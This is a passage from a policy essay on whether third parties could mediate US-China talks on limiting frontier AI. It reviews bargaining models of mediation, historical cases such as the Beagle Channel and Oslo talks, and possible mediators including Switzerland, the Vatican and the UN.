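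The mediator has its own information about whether B would fight, which is right 60% of the time. Suppose this information suggests that B would not fight. If the mediator reports this and A believes it, A's best choice is to demand 50 points, which carries a 20% risk of war. If the mediator lies and says B would fight, A demands only about 42, and the risk falls to 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore lie. A knows that such a mediator would give the same warning whatever it had learned, so A ignores the warning even when it is true.

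A, one side in a dispute, would believe a mediator who shared its interests. If war would harm the mediator as much as A, then for A to believe it, the mediator has to care about what A gets between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as A does. A mediator that cares less will exaggerate the danger to keep the peace, and one that cares more will encourage A to demand too much. Kydd thinks this explains why Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, listened in 1999 when a friendly Russian envoy warned him that NATO might invade. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, truthfully told Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. They didn't believe him, because his government leaned towards Britain.

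Even an honest and trusted mediator doesn't always make war less likely. In this example, the average risk is 12.5% with or without one, because A demands more whenever it hears that B is unlikely to fight. The mediator helps when A starts out overconfident. If war could do up to 70 points of damage to B, A would concede nothing without a mediator and face a 29% risk of war. A credible mediator would cut this to about 21%.

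Kydd suggests that an impartial mediator may be more believable about facts that neither side knows than about either side's resolve. A group known to want a halt to AI development would have trouble persuading Washington that Beijing would race ahead unless Washington offered better terms. Both governments might still trust the same group's report on whether a monitoring device worked, particularly if their own engineers could repeat the test.

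### When a go-between adds nothing

Kydd assumes that the mediator has its own source of information. In shuttle diplomacy, a mediator travels between the parties to meet each separately, so most of what it knows may come from them. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, show that this dependence can make the mediator useless.

In a version of their example, A has a 40% chance of winning a war over 100 points. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by 10 points and B's by either 10 or 50, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If A demands 50 points, B will accept in either case. If A demands 90, B will accept only if fighting would reduce its payoff by 50. The larger demand gives A 90 points half the time and a war worth 30 the other half, for an average of 60. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 50% chance of war.

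Now a mediator asks B about its costs and passes the answer to A. A will leave B only 10 points if B admits its costs are high, but 50 if B claims they are low. B will always say they are low, so A learns nothing. B might be honest with a mediator who kept the answer secret, but then A would learn nothing either.

Fey and Ramsay prove that the result holds no matter how many meetings the mediator arranges or which side it favours. Their proof assumes that the hidden information is about each side's own costs or resolve, that the mediator learns it only from the parties, and that either side can reject a settlement and fight. A mediator with independent knowledge can do better. During a crisis in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates used intelligence and war games to convince India and Pakistan that neither would gain from a war.

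The proof also compares mediation with direct talks, but some governments can't talk directly. They may have no embassies in each other's capitals, or their voters may object to any contact with the enemy. A mediator can then give them what direct talks would have, even if it can't do better.

### How a mediator can help by keeping secrets

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming a different kind of private information. In its model, each country knows its own strength but not its rival's, and strength affects what both would get from a war. Governments racing to build AI could have secrets of this kind, such as an unreleased AI system that would change the military balance.

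Suppose two countries dispute 100 points and a war would destroy 20. Each country has an even chance of being strong or weak. Two equally strong countries would each expect 40 points from a war. If one is strong and the other weak, the strong one would expect 62.5 and the weak one 17.5. A strong country that doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak expects 51.25 from fighting, so it will refuse an equal split.

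The mediator asks each country in private how strong it is, and has committed itself in advance to these rules:

| What the countries report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Always proposes 50 points each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 62.5 and 37.5 in 52% of cases, and 50 each in the other 48% |
| Both strong | Proposes 50 each in 60% of cases, and walks away in the other 40%, after which they fight |

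A strong country that is offered 50 points can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. Under these rules there is a 44% chance that the rival is weak, so fighting is also worth exactly 50 points on average, and the strong country has no reason to refuse. A weak country averages 46.75 points whether it bluffs or tells the truth, because pretending to be strong may get it more from a weak rival but risks war with a strong one. War breaks out only when both countries are strong and the mediator walks away, which happens 10% of the time.

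If the countries told each other their strength directly, a strong country would know when its rival was weak and would insist on 62.5 points. Weak countries would then have more reason to bluff. To discourage bluffing, talks between two countries that both claimed to be strong would have to collapse 77% of the time, and the overall risk of war would be 19%. A mediator cuts that risk almost in half without rewarding or punishing anyone. Hörner and colleagues find that an arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement could do no better.

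The mediator has to keep what it hears confidential, and it sometimes has to walk away even though a war will follow. If the parties expect it to keep trying, they have less to fear from bluffing. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who can't commit to walking away is no more effective than direct talks. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) also advises mediators, in a checklist, to know when to withdraw.

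Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the theory with human participants and a computer that followed the best possible rules. Participants were more willing to admit weakness to the computer than to each other, as the theory predicts, but they did not reach peaceful settlements more often. One reason is that the plan works only if everyone is honest. In the example above, a strong country is indifferent between accepting 50 points and fighting, so it does better to fight if even a few weak countries bluff.

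*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) presents a later model in which the parties don't fully know what a settlement is worth to them. The mediator meets each party repeatedly in private to help it find out. In the model, this always leads to an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation can't guarantee. Neither Washington nor Beijing knows how dangerous more capable AI will be, so they might benefit more from this kind of help than from exchanging claims about their resolve.

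### What the statistics can show

Third parties mediated about 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those after 1990. Fey and Ramsay used data on 688 disputes from 1937 to 1984 to test whether go-betweens help end them. They separated mediators who only carried messages or proposals from third parties who arbitrated or got negotiations started, and compared different phases of the same dispute.

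Encouraging direct talks, for example by providing a meeting place, nearly tripled the odds that a dispute would end. Arbitrating or getting negotiations started roughly doubled them. Go-betweens had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds to a more than threefold increase. The result fits the theory but doesn't prove that go-betweens are useless.

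Burcu Savun's research, summarised by Fey and Ramsay, suggests that mediators who know more about the parties are much more likely to succeed. Savun estimated a 40% chance of success for mediators with the most independent information about the parties, compared with 6% for those with a little and 1.4% for those with none. But Savun measured information by embassies, trade and alliances, which can also give a mediator leverage. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020), which studied peace agreements from 1989 to 2005, also found that diplomatic knowledge made a significant difference.

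Kyle Beardsley and colleagues (2006) compared styles of mediation in international crises. Mediators who used rewards and pressure did the most to produce formal agreements, while those who only helped the parties communicate did the most to reduce tension in the long run. Isak Svensson (2007) found that in civil wars from 1989 to 2003, both powerful and powerless mediators made an agreement more likely, though powerful ones did better. Powerful mediators tended to produce agreements on sharing military and territorial control, while powerless ones tended to produce agreements on sharing political office.

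Beardsley (2008) found that mediation helps end the immediate crisis, but the peace may later be more fragile than one the parties reached by themselves. A mediator's pressure or promises can make a deal attractive for a while, but the parties may want to reopen it once the mediator loses interest. This is less of a danger with a weak mediator, who has fewer artificial incentives to offer and take away.

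All these studies face a selection problem, because third parties don't choose conflicts at random. Suppose easy disputes end half the time without help and hard ones only a tenth of the time. A mediator who took only hard cases and doubled the success rate to a fifth would still seem to make matters worse. A mediator who arrived only when both sides were ready to settle would get credit for agreements they would have reached anyway. Savun estimates that the best-informed third parties had a 56% chance of becoming involved, compared with less than 1% for the least informed. Savun's method allows for this selection, but it can't account for every difference between the disputes that attract mediators and those that don't.

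An experiment described by Fey and Ramsay avoided the problem by assigning mediators at random. In it, 212 American students acted out a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators made agreement more likely whether or not they could offer rewards and punishments, but only those who could shortened the crisis and improved the results for the students. However, the students had little to lose, and they could already talk to each other by computer, which removed one of the main reasons governments use a go-between.

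### The Holy See and the Beagle Channel

Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands at the southern tip of South America. In 1977 an arbitration panel awarded them to Chile, and Argentina rejected the decision. In December 1978 Argentina's military rulers were about to invade when Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy, and they called off the attack.

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè, travelled between the two capitals. In January 1979 both governments promised not to use force and asked the Pope to mediate. In December 1980 the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands but accept limits on its rights in the surrounding waters. Chile accepted, but Argentina would not, and the talks continued for years.

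Argentina's military government lost the Falklands war in 1982 and gave up power the next year. The new civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, wanted a settlement with Chile and put it to a referendum, and more than 80% of voters supported it. The two countries signed a treaty at the Vatican in November 1984, and the peace has lasted.

The Holy See had no army or aid to offer, but both countries were largely Catholic, so refusing the Pope would have been embarrassing. He gave Argentina's rulers an excuse to stop, then a formula and a place to keep talking. But he could not make them willing to accept the formula, which took a defeat in another war and a change of government.

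### Algeria and the American hostages

In November 1979, Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The United States froze Iranian money in American banks and later tried to rescue the hostages, but failed. Iran's leaders would not negotiate directly with Washington. Serious talks began in September 1980, with Algeria as the main mediator.

According to Zartman and Touval, the United States accepted Algeria as a mediator because Algeria could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader. Algeria seems to have hoped to win American goodwill at a time when Washington was supporting its rival, Morocco. By then Iran's government had gained the domestic political benefits it wanted from holding the hostages, and it now needed money because of its war with Iraq. A new American president was about to take office, which added a deadline.

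Algerian diplomats carried proposals between the two sides and explained what each could accept. They also helped settle who would act first, since Iran didn't want to free the hostages before it had the money and the United States didn't want to pay before they were free. The two sides agreed to move nearly $8 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, which would release the money once Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran. Algeria issued the terms as declarations that both governments accepted, so they never had to sign a treaty with each other. Iran freed the 52 remaining hostages on 20 January 1981.

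This worked because the parties could complete the main exchange in a day. An earlier agreement, which Algeria helped Iran and Iraq reach in 1975, lasted only five years. Iraq gave way on their disputed border, and Iran ended its support for Kurdish rebels. Revolution weakened Iran in 1979, and the following year Iraq renounced the agreement and invaded.

### Norway's Oslo channel

Until January 1993, Israeli law banned contact with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). That month, two Israeli academics began meeting PLO officials secretly in Norway, with help from a Norwegian research institute. Israel's government could have disowned the academics if the talks had leaked. It sent officials once the talks made progress.

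Norway provided secluded houses, travel and encouragement, and its foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, carried messages in the final weeks. In September 1993 Israel and the PLO recognised each other and signed an agreement on limited Palestinian self-government.

Both sides had reasons to try. The PLO had lost money and allies by supporting Iraq in the Gulf War. Israel had faced years of Palestinian revolt, and its prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, had promised progress towards peace. Official talks in Washington had also stalled.

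The agreement left Jerusalem, refugees, borders and Israeli settlements for later negotiations. It did not clearly stop settlements from growing, and no outside authority judged whether either side was keeping its promises. Palestinian militants bombed Israeli buses, an Israeli extremist murdered Rabin in 1995, and the settler population grew substantially. Talks on the hardest questions failed in 2000, and a second uprising followed.

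The Norwegian historian Hilde Henriksen Waage has argued that Norway's lack of power also affected the terms, because Norway could keep the talks going only on conditions that Israel, the stronger side, would accept. A mediator in AI talks might be similarly tempted to favour the United States while it leads in AI.

### Pakistan and the American opening to China

The United States and China had no diplomatic relations when Richard Nixon became president in 1969. He asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, who was on good terms with both countries, to tell Beijing that he wanted better relations. Romania carried messages too. In December 1970 Pakistan delivered a reply from China's premier, Zhou Enlai, saying that an American envoy would be welcome to discuss Taiwan.

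In July 1971 Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, visited Pakistan, pretended to be ill and flew secretly to Beijing. He held two days of talks with Premier Zhou Enlai, after which the American and Chinese governments announced that Nixon would visit China.

Pakistan, which both the United States and China trusted, kept their contacts secret and provided the aeroplane that flew Kissinger to Beijing in 1971. It proposed no terms and put no pressure on either side. Both governments already wanted to talk, because Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969 and Washington wanted China's help in countering the Soviet Union and leaving Vietnam. Once Kissinger and Zhou had met, the two governments needed Pakistan much less.

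From March 1971, Pakistan's army killed large numbers of civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon avoided publicly pressuring Yahya, partly to protect the opening to China that Yahya was helping to arrange. A government that depends on a mediator may have to overlook what that mediator does elsewhere.

### When a weak mediator is worth having

These four cases show what the mediators added, but they can't show how often mediation works, because famous cases are usually ones that ended in some agreement.

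A mediator helps most when both sides want to talk but can't be seen doing so. Pakistan and Norway have provided cover for first contacts of this kind. The United States and China don't need this for AI in general, since their officials and presidents already meet. They might need it for talks on a halt, because both leaders have publicly rejected one and would look weak if a proposal leaked. A deniable meeting of experts could explore terms that neither Bessent nor He Lifeng could put forward.

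A mediator can also help by knowing something the parties don't, or by keeping what they tell it confidential. For AI, the most useful knowledge would be technical. Suppose each government privately told a trusted body which limits and checks it could accept. The body could announce only that the two lists overlapped, or say nothing if they didn't. A refusal would then do little harm to either government. Both would still be tempted to understate what they could accept, as Fey and Ramsay's model predicts, so the method would work better for finding an acceptable inspection design than for dividing chips between the two countries.

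The parties also have to value the mediator's continued involvement. Algeria's promise to release the money and the Pope's appeal for restraint mattered because the parties stood to lose something by breaking faith with either. A body that governments could ignore without embarrassment would have little influence, even if its ideas were good.

Mediators can rarely make the parties ready to agree. They can keep a proposal available and point out the harm a stalemate does, as the Vatican did for almost six years, but the parties' situation or leaders usually have to change first. If Trump expects to win the AI race and Xi expects China to catch up, a mediator has no shared need to work with.

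Verification takes more than friendly relations, which won't reveal a hidden data centre. A mediator could propose rules for inspections, as the eight non-aligned states did in 1962. It could also receive sensitive readings from both countries and report only whether each had complied, which would expose fewer secrets than letting rivals inspect each other. To do this, it would need engineers, secure equipment and access to sites, and both countries' spies would have reason to target it. This would make it an inspectorate, and it still couldn't find undeclared chips.

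A weak mediator is least able to make the parties keep their commitments. It can hold money or documents while two sides complete an exchange, but a limit on AI would require them to keep giving something up for years. Iraq abandoned its 1975 agreement with Iran when Iran became weaker, and Algeria, which had mediated the agreement, could not stop it. If one country were about to gain a decisive lead in AI, a mediator that knew could warn the other but could not restore the balance.

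## Who could mediate on AI, and whether the two powers would accept it

Third parties could help the United States and China limit frontier AI in four ways. A host gives the two delegations somewhere secure to meet. A convener brings together experts from both countries and gives them questions to work on. A mediator carries messages between the governments or proposes terms to them. An administrator helps run an agreement once it exists, for example by inspecting data centres or keeping their records. Proposals for AI mediation often mix up these roles, even though a government might accept a country as host but refuse to admit its inspectors.

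### Switzerland and Singapore

In the spring of 2025 the United States was charging 145% on most Chinese imports and China was charging 125% on American ones. The Diplomat's *Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce* describes how Swiss officials persuaded both sides to meet in Geneva. President Karin Keller-Sutter flew to Washington to press Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, while her foreign minister made the same case in Beijing. The day before the talks opened, Keller-Sutter met each delegation separately to settle the agenda and logistics. Swiss officials did not join the talks or draft any of the text. After two days, the two sides agreed to a 90-day truce that cut American tariffs to 30% and Chinese tariffs to 10%.

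The article is an opinion piece praising Swiss diplomacy and probably gives it too much credit, because tariffs that high were hurting both economies and both governments needed a way out. An analyst quoted in Swissinfo's *China–US tariff talks place Swiss diplomacy on centre stage* thinks that no other country can match Switzerland as a host, but that its ability to mediate between the two superpowers is very limited.

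Geneva had hosted the first official talks on AI a year earlier, but the neutral venue made little difference. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who used to handle China policy at the White House, called the meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. Someone who had spoken to both delegations beforehand, as Keller-Sutter did in 2025, might have discovered the mismatch in time.

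Switzerland will host another international AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Summits like this are useful for quiet diplomacy because they give American and Chinese officials an ordinary reason to be in the same city.

In April 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from American companies, Chinese universities and several other countries, who then published the Singapore Consensus on priorities for AI safety research. They divided the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems already in use. They also argued that competitors could share some of this research because everyone would gain from it. The document covered research rather than limits on AI and committed no government to anything, so its effect on official policy is hard to show.

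Singapore also has experience hosting delicate meetings, including the one between Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018. It trades heavily with both powers and is a regional hub for data centres, so it has reason to want calm but also has a stake in the rules on chips.

### The Holy See

Joanna Wiaterek's *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* sets out three possible roles for the Vatican. In the most modest, its Pontifical Academy of Sciences would invite American and Chinese scientists to a study week and publish a joint report on the risks they see. The academy held a similar week on nuclear disarmament in 2010. The second is a forum, held about every six months, where leading scientists would compare forecasts and safety concerns. The academy did this in the 1980s for scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In the boldest, Pope Leo XIV would invite officials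 to negotiate a binding agreement.

Wiaterek acknowledges several weaknesses. A single study week may influence only academics, and a regular forum would need people to keep coming when relations were bad. Officials might dismiss papal talks as idealistic unless scientists had done preparatory work. Companies, rather than governments, also make many of the important decisions about AI.

The Vatican has since hosted a meeting similar to the study week, but with a much broader guest list. On 14–16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, to discuss AI and nuclear war. According to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), the idea came from a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons and an assembly of Nobel laureates, and the Vatican provided the venue. Pugwash, whose conferences had played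 a part in the test-ban talks, was a partner.

Participants then issued the Rome Declaration, formally titled *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). They asked governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible through shared verification and evaluations. They also said no government should permit AI systems to improve themselves automatically unless people can monitor and stop them.

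The declaration goes well beyond anything Washington and Beijing have agreed, but neither government was a party to it. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the participants and names no Chinese company. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thought the declaration's value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules. Neither government has changed its position on a slowdown since.

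Pope Leo would have trouble getting a hearing in Washington because he angered Trump by criticising the Iran war, as The Straits Times' *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI* recounts. However, Vice-President JD Vance, a Catholic, has said that the church is better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI. When a reporter asked Leo in September what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks, he said that people needed to "sit down and talk" and that the experts' concerns were not "fake news", according to The Korea Times' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026).

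It would be even harder to get Beijing to accept papal mediation. The Holy See recognises Taiwan and has no formal relations with China, so an invitation to papal negotiations would raise the Taiwan dispute, which has nothing to do with AI. The Holy See and China do have a working agreement on the appointment of bishops, which shows that they can deal with each other discreetly. But the Chinese Communist Party would not feel the pressure that Argentina and Chile felt to accept a pope's help.

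Leo has also taken a side. In his May encyclical, a formal letter on church teaching, he urged governments to slow AI down. Kydd's model of mediation implies that a White House that wants to keep racing would expect him to exaggerate the danger. That suspicion matters much less if the Vatican only brings scientists together, since they can judge each other's evidence for themselves.

### The United Nations

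The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from every region, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise the evidence. This decision makes the panel's findings easier for both powers to accept, but it also means the panel cannot supply treaty terms.

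All 193 UN member states could take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time that same week. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about growth and adoption. Governments told the organisers beforehand that their first priority was building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A meeting this large can discuss principles, but neither power would use it to test a concession it might later want to deny having offered.

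The secretary-general, António Guterres, can act more freely. On 16 September 2026 he said that the countries most advanced in AI should set up contacts, exchange information and agree on common guardrails, as the superpowers had done over nuclear weapons (The Tribune's *International cooperation is more necessary than ever*). Asked about holding a summit during the General Assembly, then a week away, he said there was too little time to prepare, but that a serious international summit on AI would make sense at the right moment, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Tổng thư ký Liên hợp quốc* ("UN Secretary-General"). In November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

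These were public appeals to all the leading countries, not offers to carry messages between two of them. Trump had already, in Shenzhen, rejected global regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to pursue the framework.

Beijing is warmer towards the UN. Asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization. By July, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement, none of them Western, so Washington is unlikely to see the organization as neutral.

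### Coalitions of middle powers

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for control of frontier AI models. The 22 leaders who endorsed the call included those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Singapore, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed capability thresholds, to be set later. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

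A verification body of this kind would be an administrator, and middle powers have some of the skills it would need. Schwab and colleagues found that the twenty jurisdictions they studied had mostly built capacity to observe AI models, and that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. That is a serious weakness in a regulator, but it would matter less in a body that reported violations to Washington and Beijing and left them to respond.

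Sceptics such as the policy analyst Anton Leicht doubt that middle powers can constrain frontier developers at all. Leicht thinks these countries should concentrate on how people use AI at home, because no international instrument will bind an American government that regards AI development as a strategic necessity. Schwab and colleagues, who set out to test his argument, partly agree. They think individual middle powers can't write treaties that restrain the leading laboratories, but could build the machinery to make such treaties work.

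A coalition also has more trouble than a single state acting as a go-between, because its members must agree on every message and any of them may leak it. Norway was effective in the Oslo talks partly because it worked alone and in secret. The signatories have publicly demanded stronger oversight, which shows what result they want.

### Unofficial dialogues

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a track two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In the podcast with Hass, R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part, says the dialogue lets experts explore ideas that governments are free to deny and spend a hundred hours on a problem when officials can't. Hass says progress is uneven, and several meetings can seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot.

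Some of the participants' concerns later appeared in official talks. Xiao Qian, who represents the Tsinghua side, recommended in May that the two countries create a way to communicate about AI incidents, and in September their presidents agreed to one. But the Los Angeles Times reports that the two governments had discussed an emergency channel in 2023, so the dialogue may have reflected what officials were already considering. Hass and Edelman don't name any official decision that the dialogue changed.

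The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum, have come closer to addressing limits. In Beijing in March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI systems. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which would restrict AI development. Neither government has adopted the red lines as policy.

Private mediation organisations work more quietly. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, better known for its work in the Middle East, had brought American AI companies and Chinese experts together in Geneva twice in 2023, with both governments' knowledge. Official talks followed in 2024, but Biden and Xi had their own reasons to hold them. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, based in Geneva, consulted American and Chinese experts on a draft code of conduct for military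 AI, which it published in 2021. The presidents' statements on nuclear and military decisions overlap with parts of the draft, though this doesn't show that the draft influenced them.

During the test-ban talks, six scientists at a Pugwash conference suggested sealed monitoring stations, and within weeks American and Soviet officials were discussing where to put them. No unofficial dialogue on AI has yet had such an easily traced effect on official negotiations.

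### The candidates compared

The assessments in the table are judgments from each candidate's record.

| Candidate | Access to both sides | Own stake | Technical competence | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Good; has hosted both on trade and AI | Small, though it has its own trade disputes with Washington | Good universities, but little experience of checking frontier models | High |
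| Singapore | Good | Trade with both powers, data centres, and a public call for oversight | Active in safety research | High |
| Holy See | Mixed in Washington, poor in Beijing | Wants AI to slow down | Depends on outside scientists | High in private talks |
| United Nations | Both are members, but Washington rejects global rules | Wants a global framework | Expert panel, but no AI inspectors | Low in open meetings, higher for the secretary-general |
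| Middle-power coalition | Contacts with both, but neither signed its call | Wants oversight and a share of the benefits | Several evaluation bodies | Low |
| Unofficial dialogues | Good among experts, indirect among leaders | Organisers need the talks to continue | High, except on company secrets | High |

Switzerland and Singapore seem to be the best hosts, and either could do the preparatory work that the 2024 talks lacked. The unofficial dialogues are better at developing ideas. None of the candidates can yet inspect a large AI data centre, so whoever administers an agreement would need engineers and equipment that nobody has assembled.

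### The case against a mediator

The two presidents hardly need a third party to bring them together, since they met three times between May and November 2026. In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that diplomacy between heads of state played an "irreplaceable" guiding role in the relationship (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026)). Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "as long as you and I are in charge" they would never have a problem, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Leaders who value their personal relationship this much may see a mediator as intruding on it.

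Washington's dislike of international regulation is a further obstacle. The administration would object to a UN body with inspectors, though not to a Swiss host. Outsiders also know too little about the technology, because companies and intelligence services hold the most important facts, such as what an unreleased model can do. A mediator who knows only what the two sides choose to reveal may add nothing, as Fey and Ramsay's model predicts.

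Supporters of mediation can reply that this direct contact has produced no limits on frontier AI. Leaders who talk in front of the press also have little chance to explore an idea they have both publicly rejected.

The reply is only partly convincing. Direct talks have avoided limits mainly because neither government has shown that it wants them, and a mediator could not change that by arranging better meetings. A mediator would be useful if one or both governments were privately more willing to accept limits than they say in public. Outsiders cannot be sure whether they are, which is a reason to keep a discreet channel open, since doing so takes little effort.

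Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring the two powers together. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he supports a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, in which countries would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and joint responses. Washington might reject a global compact, but the two governments could still use its definitions for their incident channel, which has none yet. A third party can contribute proposed terms in this way without being appointed as a mediator.

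### What each government might accept

Both governments already accept third-party hosts for talks and let their experts attend unofficial dialogues, but neither has publicly asked a third party to mediate on AI. China's support for the UN suggests that it would accept a UN role more readily than the United States would. But China could support a forum where every country has a voice and still not want an outsider to shape a deal with Washington.

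Both powers might tolerate technical work as a next step. Their engineers could test location signals or network monitors on ordinary chips at a laboratory in Singapore or Switzerland. They would not need to reveal any models, and neither government would have to admit that it was considering a limit. The results would be useful even if no mediator became involved.

An outside administrator would be the hardest for Washington to accept, and the two powers could do without one by inspecting each other, as Plan A proposes. An outside body could expose fewer secrets, but how much that matters depends on whether Washington and Beijing fear a foreign institution less than each other's inspectors.
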